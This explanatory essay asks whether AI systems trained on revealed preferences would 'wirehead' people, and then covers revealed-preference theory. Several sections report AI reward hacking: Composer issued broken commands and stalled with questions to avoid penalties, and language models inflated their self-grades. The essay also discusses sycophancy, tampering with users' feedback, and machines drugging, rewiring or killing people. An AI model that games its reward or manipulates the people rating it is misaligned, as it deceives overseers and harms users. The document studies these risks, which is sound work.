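# Superintelligent assistants that satisfy revealed preferences, and the risk of wireheading humanity

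## What revealed preferences, wireheading and reward tampering are

An AI assistant can learn what people want from which suggestions they accept, which answers they rate highly, and what they come back for. Economists call wants inferred from behavior "revealed preferences". Some writers on AI safety worry about having a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task, satisfy those preferences. It might be easier for such a system to change people until almost anything satisfies them than to give them what they want now. The usual name for that outcome is the wireheading of humanity, after a fictional addiction to electric current in the brain.

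*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a small working example. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab feature suggested a programmer's next edit. The programmer either pressed Tab to accept the suggestion or kept typing. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and the acceptances and rejections became training data.

Jackson and his co-authors give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected score of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is better than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25. A scoring rule like this is a reward function. Reinforcement learning trains a system to make the score high. The system acts with some randomness, software records the score for each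 action, and an update makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

The probability p rises when the suggestion is better. It also rises if the programmer gets into the habit of pressing the key without reading, and the expected score goes up by the same amount. Jackson and colleagues report no such change in their users, and their simplified reward gives little reason to expect one. It counts one suggestion at a time, so if a suggestion starts a habit that leads to more acceptances next week, those acceptances add nothing to that suggestion's score. A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps over which it adds up its reward, and a longer horizon would include next week's acceptances.

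### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

People inferred wants from choices long before computers existed. Economists of the 1870s explained buying by utility, a balance of felt pleasure over pain that no outsider could observe. *The Road to Rationalization* (Hands) describes two later moves away from that idea. In the 1930s and 1940s economists kept only a ranking of options as better or worse, and the theory of revealed preference, which dates from 1938, started from choices themselves. Samuelson, who invented the theory, recalled the problem he had wanted to escape in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). Nobody could properly define satisfaction, let alone measure it. An economist asked what people maximise could only give the circular answer that they would not have acted as they did unless it satisfied them most.

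Samuelson wanted a claim that purchases could refute. Suppose coffee costs 1 dollar and tea costs 2. A shopper spends 7 dollars on one coffee and three teas, though three coffees and one tea would have cost only 5. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends 7 dollars on three coffees and one tea, though the first week's basket would now have cost only 5. The shopper has chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper. Nobody with one stable ranking who always prefers more would buy this way. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such pairs of choices. Economists can check it using only prices and quantities, without asking about anyone's feelings.

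Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, says that the revealed preference approach let economists drop an outdated psychology of pleasure, though he denies that choices always show what a person really prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists never accepted the radical form of Samuelson's idea, in which a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. The weaker practice of inferring preferences from choices survived. Its simplest rule is that X counts as at least as good as Y if the person ever picks X when Y is available.

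A stated preference is what a person says she wants. A reflective preference is what she would want after informed, unhurried thought, and philosophers define it in several ways. Harsanyi's version is the "informed" preference, the one a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. His test case is a drug addict, whose choices reveal a preference for the drug. If the addict decides after careful thought to quit, and shows it by seeking medical help, Harsanyi counts quitting as the informed preference, however often willpower fails. If equally careful thought led the addict to decide to keep using the drug, he would accept that as the informed preference instead.

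An assistant that learned only from this addict's behaviour would supply the drug. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that an assistant with access only to revealed preferences may serve short-term goals in ways that harm long-term well-being, especially where a company makes money from quick gratification.

Reflective preferences would be a better target, but nobody can observe them. Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers no easy way to work out what a given person's would be. A training signal has to come from something a computer can record, so developers use what people do and say.

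### How assistants learn from ratings

Tab was unusual in learning from live users within hours. Jackson and colleagues note that most developers of language models train on fixed datasets or on the judgements of paid labellers. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer, including ones no person has read. Developers then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, with that score as the reward.

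Turning marks into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility to the chooser and β measures how reliably the person picks the better thing. For two answers A and B this gives

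P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B))).

The rater is equally likely to pick either answer when β is 0. If β is 1 and answer A is better by one unit, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the preference model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class these comparisons as stated preferences because the rater reports a judgement. But researchers also use the same equation to infer preferences from ordinary behaviour, so they treat an acceptance, a click and a considered verdict all as noisy evidence of one underlying reward.

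An assistant in training can raise its score by changing the people who rate it only if it keeps learning from their new ratings. Once engineers have frozen the preference model, it can inflate its score only by finding answers that the model overrates. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor kept learning from users when it extended its method from Tab to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor turned users' responses into reward and released a new version as often as every five hours. They count the person directing Composer as part of its environment. In a comparison test, users of the improved version sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The code may have got better, but the figure alone cannot rule out that users had come to expect less.

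### Wireheading in machines and in people

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 novella, for addicts who run current into the pleasure centres of their brains. His stories mention 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever for similar stimulation. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, mistakenly traces the word, and not just the idea, to these experiments. Wireheading now means obtaining a reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. Tomasik (2014) applies one such definition to drug users, animals and machines.

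A machine's reward is a number that a physical device computes, and a capable enough machine might interfere with that device. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a program that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts the score.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built a simple version of wireheading with two small language models. In one condition, the model's grade for its own work was its reward. On one-sentence news summaries, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. When that overlap set the reward instead, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Models whose self-grades had no effect on reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade set the reward,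 so overconfidence accounts for more than half of the inflation and the incentive for the rest.

Their accompanying proof assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, that cheating always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. A single step of honest work then loses at least 1 − r compared with cheating, whatever weight the system gives the future, so the best policy is to cheat every time. This result depends almost entirely on the assumptions that cheating is always available and always yields the maximum reward.

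Reward tampering is a system's interference with the process that computes its own reward. Researchers distinguish it from exploiting loopholes in the scoring rule. Jackson and colleagues found two such loopholes in Composer's live training. Their system discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. In both cases Composer left the scoring rule unchanged, and the designers repaired it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares exploiting a loophole to a corporation acting immorally within the letter of the law, and tampering to a corporation setting out to influence the law itself. A better scoring rule can in principle fix loopholes, as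 *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the rule.

Wireheading humans means putting them into states that register as satisfaction, through stimulation, drugs, experiences or altered desires. In the example from AISafety.info, an AI with the goal of making humans happy pumps them full of heroin. The term covers three different outcomes. People might feel great pleasure. They might crave more of something without enjoying it much, because wanting, the drive to seek a thing, and liking, the pleasure it gives, can occur separately. Tomasik allows that brain stimulation may produce pleasant sensations, cravings or both. Or people might have their desires replaced by ones that are easier to meet, without any particular pleasure or craving. In all three cases, someone who presses a button all day reveals a preference for the button,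 so a system that learns from behaviour cannot easily tell the cases apart.

Tomasik doubts that sophisticated machines would wirehead themselves. A machine that judges each plan by its present goals before acting should reject a plan to fake its reward, because faking it would end its pursuit of those goals. He calls this speculative. Even if he is right, such a machine could still wirehead people. If its present goal is for people to register as satisfied, drugging them would serve that goal without any change to the machine's code. This is closer to Tomasik's example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a light bulb forever than to a machine wireheading itself, since the robot has faked nothing.

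The machine and human senses of wireheading overlap when a machine's reward is a person's approval. The person is then part of the system that computes the score, like the sensor on the game board. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this case "particularly concerning" because the machine gains an incentive to coerce or harm the person to get reward, and *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes an incentive to "hack" the human. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "feedback tampering" for any improper influence on how a reward function is trained, including a machine forging its own software update. From here on, this report uses the term only for reward tampering that works by changing the people whose feedback sets the reward, since that is the sense relevant to wireheading humans. Everitt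 and colleagues mention a possible present-day case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes.

Feedback gaming is milder than tampering. An assistant games feedback when it wins good ratings by exploiting flaws in how people rate, without changing what they value. Much sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, is feedback gaming. For example, an assistant that praises a poet's bad poem is gaming the feedback. If months of praise leave the poet caring only about praise, and the poet's ratings rise as a result, the assistant has tampered with the feedback.

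### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument about superintelligence fits into a short list.

1. The system takes whatever actions maximise people's apparent satisfaction, as its reward function measures it.
2. Its actions can influence what registers as satisfaction in those people.
3. Influencing people costs less, for the same measured satisfaction, than serving the wants they already have.
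4. Nothing in the system's objective forbids influencing them.
5. The system is capable enough to succeed.

If all five hold, the system's best strategy is to wirehead the people it serves. As in the proof by Africa and Ting, the conclusion follows easily from the assumption that a shortcut is available and yields more reward than honest work. The dispute is over whether to accept that assumption.

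Premise 1 depends partly on what behaviour can reveal, because a system that tracked reflective preferences would fall outside it. It also depends on which signals companies train on, and records of deployed assistants provide evidence about this. Brain-stimulation experiments and trials with human users bear on premise 2. Formal models bear most directly on premise 3. They show when an objective has an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy under it changes how the user's preferences develop. Experiments on language models test whether training finds such policies in practice. Work on alternative objectives addresses premise 4. Surveys and philosophical cases about engineered pleasure support none of the five premises, because they concern whether people would accept the result and whether it would be bad for them.

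Evidence for premise 2 is easy to mistake for evidence for premise 3. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that an assistant's recommendations can shift people's preferences in harmful ways even when its reward matches their true utility. If so, a change in users' preferences does not show that changing them was the easier way to get a high score.

Nobody can test premise 5 directly. At the end of 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest assistants often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But there is not yet a system that far outperforms every human at nearly everything and could change what people want even if they resisted.

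## The argument that a machine told to satisfy people would rewire them

Most of this argument is older than chatbots. Writers imagined a machine with a single goal and enough power to achieve it, then asked what the easiest way to do so would be.

### Genies and smiling faces

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, throughout the universe and for ever, whatever moral theory its owner gives it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it. The genie follows the wording of its instructions without common sense and can use methods no human would expect. If the owner tells it that pleasure is the only good, it turns everything it can reach into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable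 experience there is. Muehlhauser and Helm think a superintelligence would behave similarly. A machine with the goal of minimising human suffering, for example, could eliminate it by painlessly killing everyone. Such a machine has goals about the world and not about its own reward signal, so, like the one Tomasik describes, it would have no reason to wirehead itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this "perverse instantiation", which *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) explains as fulfilling a goal in a way that is literally correct but unintended. In Bostrom's examples, each correction to the goal rules out one method and leaves the machine free to use the next easiest. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine paralyses their facial muscles. If the designers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part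 of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then making that recognition the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the idea in a mailing-list exchange with Hibbard (2003). He said that a machine could satisfy this goal by giving people "euphoride", his name for a happiness drug, or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the machine would appear to work properly until it had the power to replace humans.

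Yudkowsky later replaced the mannequins with molecule-sized smiley faces covering the galaxy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one kind of neural network. He also thought the scenario contradicted itself, because it required a machine to be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

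Hibbard's answer works fairly well against the mannequins and the smiley faces, since a better recogniser would reject them, but it doesn't address the drug. A drugged person's smile is a real human smile, so even a perfect recogniser of happy expressions would count it. By 2008, as he recalls in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard had changed the target to people's long-term life satisfaction, which would rule out a brief high but perhaps not a permanent one.

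### Pleasure, desire and choice

These stories conflate three targets. A machine that maximised pleasure would leave people in a different condition from one that maximised the satisfaction of their desires, and one that maximised revealed preference might leave them worse off than either.

Pleasure is the simplest case. Muehlhauser and Helm rely on a theory from neuroscience that sensations are pleasant only when small regions of the brain, called hedonic hotspots, add a "pleasure gloss" to them. A machine with this definition of pleasure could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. Or it could add the gloss to one experience that takes almost no resources to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground. If the designers had defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer, the machine would not need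 people. It could build trillions of tiny digital minds and set each one's reward signal to the highest number it could hold.

Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants actually happens, even if the person believes it has. A machine therefore can't satisfy a parent's desire for her children to be safe by giving her a convincing illusion that they are. But it can still change what she wants. Muehlhauser and Helm think the machine would probably satisfy desires better by rewiring people to be fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building and maintaining a utopia for them as they are now.

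One reason the machine might rewire people is that their preferences are incoherent. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 1981 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. Of a different group, told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. No policy can match both sets of answers. A simpler case is a person who prefers a house by the sea to one in the city, the city to the mountains, and the mountains to the sea. Whichever house the machine provides, she would rather have another. If it removes just one of these preferences, it can give her a house she would not swap.

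The other reason the machine would rewire people is that their desires can conflict. If two runners both want to win the same race, the machine can satisfy at most one of them, but it can satisfy both if all they want is to lie on the ground.

These considerations show that no machine could completely satisfy everyone as they are now, but not that rewiring is the best alternative. A machine could instead satisfy most desires, or the more important ones. Rewiring is the best option only if the machine's goal is to maximize total satisfaction and the total counts the new desires. If the goal refers to the desires people had when the machine started, replacing those desires does nothing to achieve it. Nor does the goal require rewired people to feel much pleasure. If the machine makes someone want to lie on the ground, lying there satisfies her desire even if she barely enjoys it.

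A machine built to satisfy revealed preferences succeeds if people keep choosing what it offers, even if they take no pleasure in it and have no settled desire for it. Suppose a general assistant makes offers all day and receives the simplified reward that Cursor's engineers gave for Tab, 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each rejection. The numbers of offers here are invented. A contented user who wants only 40 things a day and accepts all 40 offers yields 30 points. An ordinary user who considers 1,000 offers and accepts 40% of them yields 150, and a compulsive user who accepts 99% of the 1,000 yields 740. The contented user scores lowest because satisfied people stop asking for things. The reward is highest for a user with a strong, constant appetite for something easy to supply.

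A small change to the scoring reverses the result. If the score is the proportion of offers that people accept, the machine scores 100% with the contented user and does best when people have a few easy wants. So "maximise revealed preference" could lead either to craving or to replaced desires, depending on what the software counts. The heroin model, a thought experiment in which a machine creates the preference it then infers from behaviour, describes the craving version.

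In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related claim about social media. An algorithm that picks posts to get clicks can show people what they already like, but Russell argues that it can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks that users with extreme political views may be easier to predict. More generally, he worries that machines built to satisfy people's preferences will make those preferences easier to satisfy. An algorithm needs very little intelligence and no brain surgery to change people in this way, as long as it learns from their clicks for long enough.

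### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gives the fullest case against these stories. His title refers to a 2012 *New Yorker* article in which Gary Marcus warned that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore points out that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this as the way to universal happiness, yet in these stories a machine can propose it and still count as superintelligent. The machine understands the world well enough that nobody can stop it, but it also believes that being kind to people might mean violently forcing something on them.

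Loosemore traces the contradiction to an assumption he calls the doctrine of logical infallibility: once the machine has reached a conclusion, no later evidence can make it doubt its own reasoning. But a superintelligence would know that it was fallible. It would know that abstract concepts such as happiness have blurred edges, that its probabilities might be wrong, and that it had cut some searches short for lack of time. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the machine that the drip is a perfect example of a design error. The story works only if the machine replies "I don't care", and he thinks no coherent system could say that while knowing how often its reasoning goes wrong. A machine with this flaw would more likely notice it and redesign itself.

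He also objects to the design the stories assume, in which a machine reasons by formal logic from explicit goal statements, so that one badly worded goal can ruin everything. Nobody has built a machine of that kind with general intelligence. Human brains, of which there were about seven billion when he wrote, do have it, and they seem to work by balancing many weak constraints at once. In a machine built that way, "maximise happiness" would be one of thousands of influences on its behaviour, and people's screams would also influence what it did.

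Loosemore also responds to a 2011 passage by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had agreed that a machine should check its goals against what its programmers meant, but he warned that if its goal was to "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code", the best method might be to rewire the programmers' brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them without consulting them first. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides everything else, and says a designer could easily make it one of the machine's lowest priorities.

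Loosemore is right about the machine he describes, but it differs from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's machine maximises its programmers' satisfaction, which rewiring them increases, whereas Loosemore's follows an "ask first" rule for every action, including rewiring. Premise 4 of the argument, that nothing in the objective forbids influencing people, is therefore false of Loosemore's machine. The rule might well stop a dopamine drip, but it would be much harder to apply to an assistant that influences people a little in every conversation, because the assistant would have to ask about every sentence.

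### Knowing and caring

The usual reply to Loosemore is that a machine can know what people want without caring about it. In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, the machine may fully understand that its makers did not mean for it to use electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness. It therefore uses its knowledge of what they meant only for planning, for instance to predict that they will try to switch it off.

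People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet plenty of people who know this use contraception, and nobody thinks they have made an error of reasoning. The machine can likewise learn from the programmers' protests that they wanted something else, but the protests are not evidence that the drip fails to produce pleasure. Loosemore's point about fallibility would give the machine a reason to check its facts, but it might check them thoroughly and still go ahead.

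An obvious remedy is to give the machine the goal of doing what its makers mean. Defenders of the argument used to answer that the makers have to write the goal before the machine can understand what they mean, and that by the time it can, it is already pursuing the goal as written.

Petersen offers a more careful defence of optimism than Loosemore's. He starts from Bostrom's own view that human values are too complex to program, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. To settle such questions, a machine must make its goals and beliefs coherent, and Petersen argues that this reasoning, combined with some beliefs that any superintelligence would have, leads to ethical behaviour. He accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, since someone could coherently want as much suffering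 as possible. Even if the argument works for complex goals, it helps less when the goal is a count of clicks or acceptances, because a count leaves the machine very little to interpret.

Modern language models learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text before developers train them to follow instructions, so understanding no longer comes too late to inform that training. A current assistant told to make someone happy will probably ask what is wrong. The Golem Genie's extreme literalness is a poor description of such systems, and on this point Loosemore and Hibbard were closer to the truth than their critics.

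*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that the training data fit two goals equally well, so training could produce either. One is to do what is genuinely helpful, and the other is to do whatever makes people say that the assistant is being helpful. In everyday use the two usually lead to the same answers, but they lead to different ones when the assistant can easily change what people will say, as in the wireheading argument. Good behaviour in everyday use is therefore only weak evidence of how the assistant would behave in that situation.

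*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. It argues that developers don't need to give a system perfect long-term goals. They need systems that follow instructions safely, which depends most on a readiness to reject options that involve going rogue. This motivation can be somewhat wrong without causing the disaster that a slightly wrong goal might cause in an unstoppable maximiser. The proposal is a modern version of Loosemore's "ask first" rule, and it too works better against surgery than against gradual changes in people's tastes.

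### Stranger goals and ordinary customers

Yudkowsky and Soares now doubt that a superintelligence would leave any contented humans. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells several stories from their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), about Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to maximise users' engagement. In the simplest, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider far too simple to be realistic, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and forces them to chat and express delight all day. With one minor complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds some. With a larger one, it finds that strings of nonsense trigger its engagement detector better than conversation does, so it arranges to receive them forever. In the last version, it comes to prefer angry partners to happy ones, for reasons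 no one could have predicted.

Yudkowsky and Soares base this on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that ate nutritious food, but it gave humans a taste for sugar rather than a desire for nutrition, and that taste served them well enough until they could manufacture sweets. Training adjusts a network toward whatever scores well, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce similar substitutes, which will stop matching the intended goal once the system has new options. If they are right, the wireheading argument fails at premise 1. The system would not be pursuing people's satisfaction at all, and people could not rely on being useful to it for their safety. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) accordingly gives human extinction as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

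Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this argument favors an analogy over direct evidence. Companies give AI systems new tools and abilities all the time, and people rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its internal state, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. That reply is fair for what chatbots say, but weaker for what they do over long tasks with real tools. Yudkowsky and Soares also still need to explain what a well-meaning system would do differently.

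A much tamer forecast, which has come up in discussion of Barnett's views, is that AI systems will serve people's ordinary revealed preferences, roughly as companies do now. They will supply what people buy and make people richer, without asking what those people would want after long reflection. If people buy meat, the systems will help produce it, even if most buyers would turn against it after enough thought. This need not be as amoral as it sounds, since people also express their values through boycotts, laws and political pressure. For example, many companies have promised to use only cage-free eggs, although relatively few shoppers choose them.

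In this forecast nobody rewires anyone, because customers can leave and forcing electrodes on them would be a crime. I think that answers the worry about the dopamine drip well, but it is less convincing against Russell's social media algorithm, which broke no law and had plenty of willing users. Companies have always tried to shape what their customers want as well as supply it, so serving revealed preferences "as markets do" would include advertising.

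### Getting there gradually

In another version of the argument, the danger comes from many companies using machine learning rather than from a single machine with a plan. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes something like this in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure but badly for other goals, and that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful. So society gets better at raising people's reported life satisfaction faster than it gets better at helping them live good lives, and better at persuading them faster than at helping them work out what is true. For a while people notice the difference and correct for it. Christiano fears that human reasoning will eventually be unable to withstand the manipulation this process produces, and that there will be no particular moment at which things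 have clearly gone wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives another reason the usual corrections might stop working. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems can do most of this, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, while the same systems produce a growing share of the culture that shapes those wants. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about people losing influence. A population that is easy to please, and so would complain little, is only one form this could take.

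The gradual version of the argument needs weaker assumptions than the genie version. No system has to be able to overpower anyone, so premise 5 is mostly unnecessary, and no system has to discover the strategy by reasoning. Suppose companies test many small changes and keep those that bring users back, and one change a month raises the time people spend with a product by 1% through habit alone. After five years, people would spend about 82% more time with it, although nobody intended this and no single change was large enough to worry about. These numbers are made up, and a real effect would eventually level off, if only because people's time is limited.

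Competition also works against the drift. A single machine that served everyone for ever could invest heavily in making people easier to please, because it would receive all the later benefits. A company that did the same would also help its rivals, since its customers would become easier for anyone to satisfy. It gains more from a habit that only its own product can feed. So if competing companies do change what people want, they seem likelier to create cravings for particular brands than universal contentment. Competitors can also make money by helping people break a habit, as sellers of nicotine patches do.

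### What imagined machines can establish

One bad case is enough to show that a goal is unsafe to give to an unlimited maximiser. Drugging people to make them smile is such a case for Hibbard's original goal. Anyone who proposes a similar goal has to explain why the machine would be unable to do this, would be forbidden to do it, or would score fewer points by doing it.

The stories are much weaker as predictions. One reply to Loosemore defends them as "merely illustrative", on the grounds that designers could guard against any particular disaster but there will be many more that they haven't thought of. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up any claim that wireheading is more likely than the other disasters on the list. Anyone who claims that has to show that changing people would take fewer resources than serving them, and Muehlhauser and Helm don't estimate what either would take.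 Nobody knows how to rewire a brain to be permanently satisfied, let alone eight billion. The comparison also depends on how far ahead the machine plans, because rewiring may be mostly a single large effort, while a utopia needs upkeep every year.

We can't tell whether training would produce a system with a particular goal just by thinking about the goal. Muehlhauser and Helm assume that the machine pursues human satisfaction, and conclude that it would leave people lying happily on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction because they assume that training misses the target. Both conclusions follow reasonably well from their assumptions, but choosing between the assumptions requires evidence about how trained systems behave.

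## Whether preferences can be read off behaviour

Both of those predictions assume a fixed goal. A machine might instead infer what people want from what they do, so its designers would not have to define happiness. Economists have studied this kind of inference since Samuelson, but they can prove less than the phrase "revealed preference" suggests.

### What consistent choices prove

The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies across longer chains. A shopper's purchases might rank basket A over B, B over C and C over A, even though no two of them conflict directly. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such loops. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) define it precisely in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more,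 and strictly preferred if the other cost less. Purchases satisfy GARP if no chain of these comparisons leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict preference.

Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, there is a utility function, a rule that gives each basket a number, under which every purchase was the best she could afford. The function can be chosen so that it has no jumps and always rises when she gets more of everything. The last condition matters because a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

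An addict can pass easily. In this invented example she has $100 a week for heroin and meals.

| Week | Price of a dose | Price of a meal | Doses bought | Meals bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | $15 | $5 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | $5 | $15 | 8 | 4 |

In week 1 she could have had week 2's basket for $80. In week 3 she could have had week 1's for $90 or week 2's for $60. The comparisons never run the other way, because each time the better basket would have cost more than $100. So her choices rank week 3 above week 1 and week 1 above week 2, with no loop. If d is doses and m is meals, one utility function that fits is the smallest of these three numbers:

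10d + 10m − 80, 30d + 10m − 200, and 5d + 15m − 60.

It scores her three baskets 20, 0 and 40, and each week no other basket she could have afforded scores higher than the one she bought.

In week 2 the heroin user could have bought 20 meals and no heroin, but she bought six doses and two meals. By this test she preferred what she bought, and the result would be the same if she had spent the week begging a doctor to help her quit. Afriat's theorem shows that she acts as if she were maximising something, but not that she wants it. The theorem also doesn't single out one function. An appendix to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that where the data leave two purchases unranked, some preferences that fit the data rank the first higher and others the second.

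Passing the test is also weak evidence of rationality, because someone who chose at random among hundreds of goods would nearly always pass. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) measured the share of all possible ways of spending a budget that satisfy GARP. In their example with two purchases, the share is 40/49, or about 82%, with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed and relative prices keep varying within limits, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as goods are added. A shopper fails only if she concentrates her spending on particular goods, and most ways of dividing money among hundreds of goods spread it thinly.

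Some economists treat addicts as consistent planners, following a 1988 theory by Becker and Murphy, and Demuynck derived GARP-style tests of whether consumption data fit that theory. Piccoli and Tiezzi point out that the demand equation usually derived from it would fit smokers just as well if their plans kept changing. They built a more detailed test to distinguish consistent from changing plans, and their data on Russian smokers did not reject consistent planning. Even clear evidence of consistent planning would not settle whether an addict's choices reveal her preferences, since she can plan sensibly around a craving she would rather not have.

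### One behaviour, many explanations

AI researchers have a harder problem than economists, because they try to infer what people want without assuming that people choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R scores each action in each situation by what she really wants. Her planner p, which includes all her biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will, turns that reward into behaviour. The result is her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a machine knows π, and so can predict her perfectly, and ask whether it could then work out R.

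A machine cannot work out a person's preferences from behaviour alone. A planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's behaviour. Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. A heroin addict's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving heroin, hating it, or caring only about postage stamps. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

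The usual way to dismiss the postage-stamp explanation is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find that some of the shortest explanations reveal nothing about what the addict wants. For example, she might want nothing at all and have a planner that is just a list of what she does. She might want only to do exactly what she does, and be perfect at it. Or she might want to do anything else, and fail every time. These explanations add very little to a description of her policy, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy.

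The same reversal works on a sensible explanation. Suppose she wants to be healthy but pursues health imperfectly. If we reverse her reward, so that she wants to be ill, and also reverse her planner, so that it works against whatever reward it receives, her behaviour stays the same and the program needs only a few more instructions. A machine that adopted the reversed explanation would try to make her ill. The proof allows a small difference in length between the two programs, which depends on the programming language, so it doesn't show that the two explanations are exactly equally likely.

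Armstrong and Mindermann give a less formal argument that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones. The sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a bias, which people disagree about across and within cultures, and individuals sometimes change their own answers. This argument is less convincing, because complicated behaviour needs a long description anyway, and if brains really do contain something like wants and a planner, the shortest description might be one that copies them. But even then the reversed explanation would be nearly as short.

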